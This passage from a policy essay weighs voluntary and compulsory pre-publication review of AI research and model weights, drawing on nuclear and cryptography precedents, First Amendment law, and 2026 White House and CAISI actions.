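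Hatz describes two further complications from the works she reviewed. A study of technology races found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Another work, on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, found that sharing the more complex technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI company might likewise have to reveal a good deal about its model to explain a safety finding fully, though it could often publish the test without the details of the model.

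### Could voluntary review work?

Voluntary review worked for fission and cryptography partly because few researchers and journals were involved. AI researchers work in many countries and often post papers online before any editor sees them.

The amount of reading is not the main obstacle to reviewing AI papers. In the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 review, about 80 part-time reviewers went through more than 18,000 secret reports. If AI researchers submitted 20,000 papers a year and each reviewer checked two a day for 250 days, the work would take 40 full-time reviewers. At $250,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year. That is a small sum for the federal government, but it equals the entire annual budget that Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports for CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI.

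Deciding what to hold back would be much harder for AI. The reviewers in 1957 applied detailed rules to the government's own secret reports, whereas AI researchers do not agree on which results are dangerous. If officials objected to about two papers in 46, as the NSA did, 20,000 AI papers a year would lead to around 870 disputes. Joliot's objection of 1939 would also apply, because an American who held back a result could lose the credit to a foreign group that published it.

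A voluntary review agreement among the few companies that train the most powerful models would be easier to run. There are about as many of these companies as there were laboratories that Szilard wanted to bring together, and they already keep many results to themselves. The review would mostly cover new models rather than papers. It would need a reviewer whose judgment the companies respected, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a possible reviewer, has lost staff and has no permanent director.

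### The legal obstacles

A compulsory system for privately funded research would need a new law. Mark and Scher found that no agency has the power to classify such work. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and AI is plainly such a question. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an earlier order on AI, is a poor substitute for a new law. It lets the President secure scarce supplies for national defense, but model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them.

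Even with a new law, an order against publishing a paper would be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The injunction against *The Progressive* is the nearest precedent, but it came from a trial court and concerned a weapon whose effects were well known. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown that AI could cause comparable destruction.

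The attack on Hugging Face gives the government somewhat better evidence that AI systems can do real damage. It would still be weak support for restricting a paper, because running agents caused the harm, not readers of a paper.

Weights may be easier to restrict than papers. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written the encryption program Snuffle as an academic project, that software could be speech. The appeals court later distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody reads to learn another person's ideas. The inference is sensible, but the Supreme Court has never ruled whether software is speech.

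They also think courts would more readily accept a licensing system for models than a ban on publishing research. If the license affected speech, the system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Before the licensing rules took effect, two White House reviews could last up to 90 days each, and a public comment period would usually add 30 to 60 days, so these steps alone could take 240 days. Congress could exempt the agency from some of them.

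The government would still have to enforce a classification law. In 2023 members of an online chat service circulated secret American assessments of the war in Ukraine, although everyone who produced them was bound by strict rules. AI research would be harder to contain, because someone who receives it may be able to start using it on a home computer.

Officials have more freedom when the government is paying, because they can put security terms in a contract. Such contracts could also influence private companies that value government business enough to accept the terms.

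### What Washington and the companies had done by October 2026

The Trump administration has mostly used informal arrangements. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This restricts the product but not research papers, so it resembles an export license more than classification.

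The White House also finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, while large technology companies offered ideas that would preserve their federal contracts.

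In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read it but that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Some of this secrecy could be justified, because a full list of the dangerous abilities that officials test for might show an attacker what to look for. The Army similarly feared that its 1946 declassification guide would reveal the overall picture. But a small developer cannot follow rules it has not read, and outsiders cannot tell whether the rules are sensible. The NSA's review of cryptography papers was fairer in this respect, because the agency consulted the technical societies about its scope.

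Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. If companies feel unable to refuse, the framework has become what George Davida feared the NSA's voluntary review would lead to.

CAISSI has become less open too. Independent en Español reports that it has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention. The critics' worry resembles what Zaidi and Dafoe found about the 1940s, when the few people who held the facts could win arguments without showing their evidence.

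The leading companies have asked for more oversight, at least in public. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation and rigorous testing of powerful models. Trump rejected AI regulation in his speech to the United Nations that month. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has since set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, but none on scientific publication. A separate group of presidential advisers will study the risks.

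The arrest at OpenAI has also revived an older argument about whom to trust. Humans First, an advocacy group, wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals who work at AI companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, points out that even without stealing a model, a spy can learn a lot from what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right, and companies have good reason to limit who can access their model weights. But engineers take their know-how with them when they leave, so a rule that drove out foreign engineers in general could repeat the mistake the United States made with Qian Xuesen, on a much larger scale.

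Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. A ban like the one in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could now keep companies' models from Britain's AI testing institute, which has about eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart.
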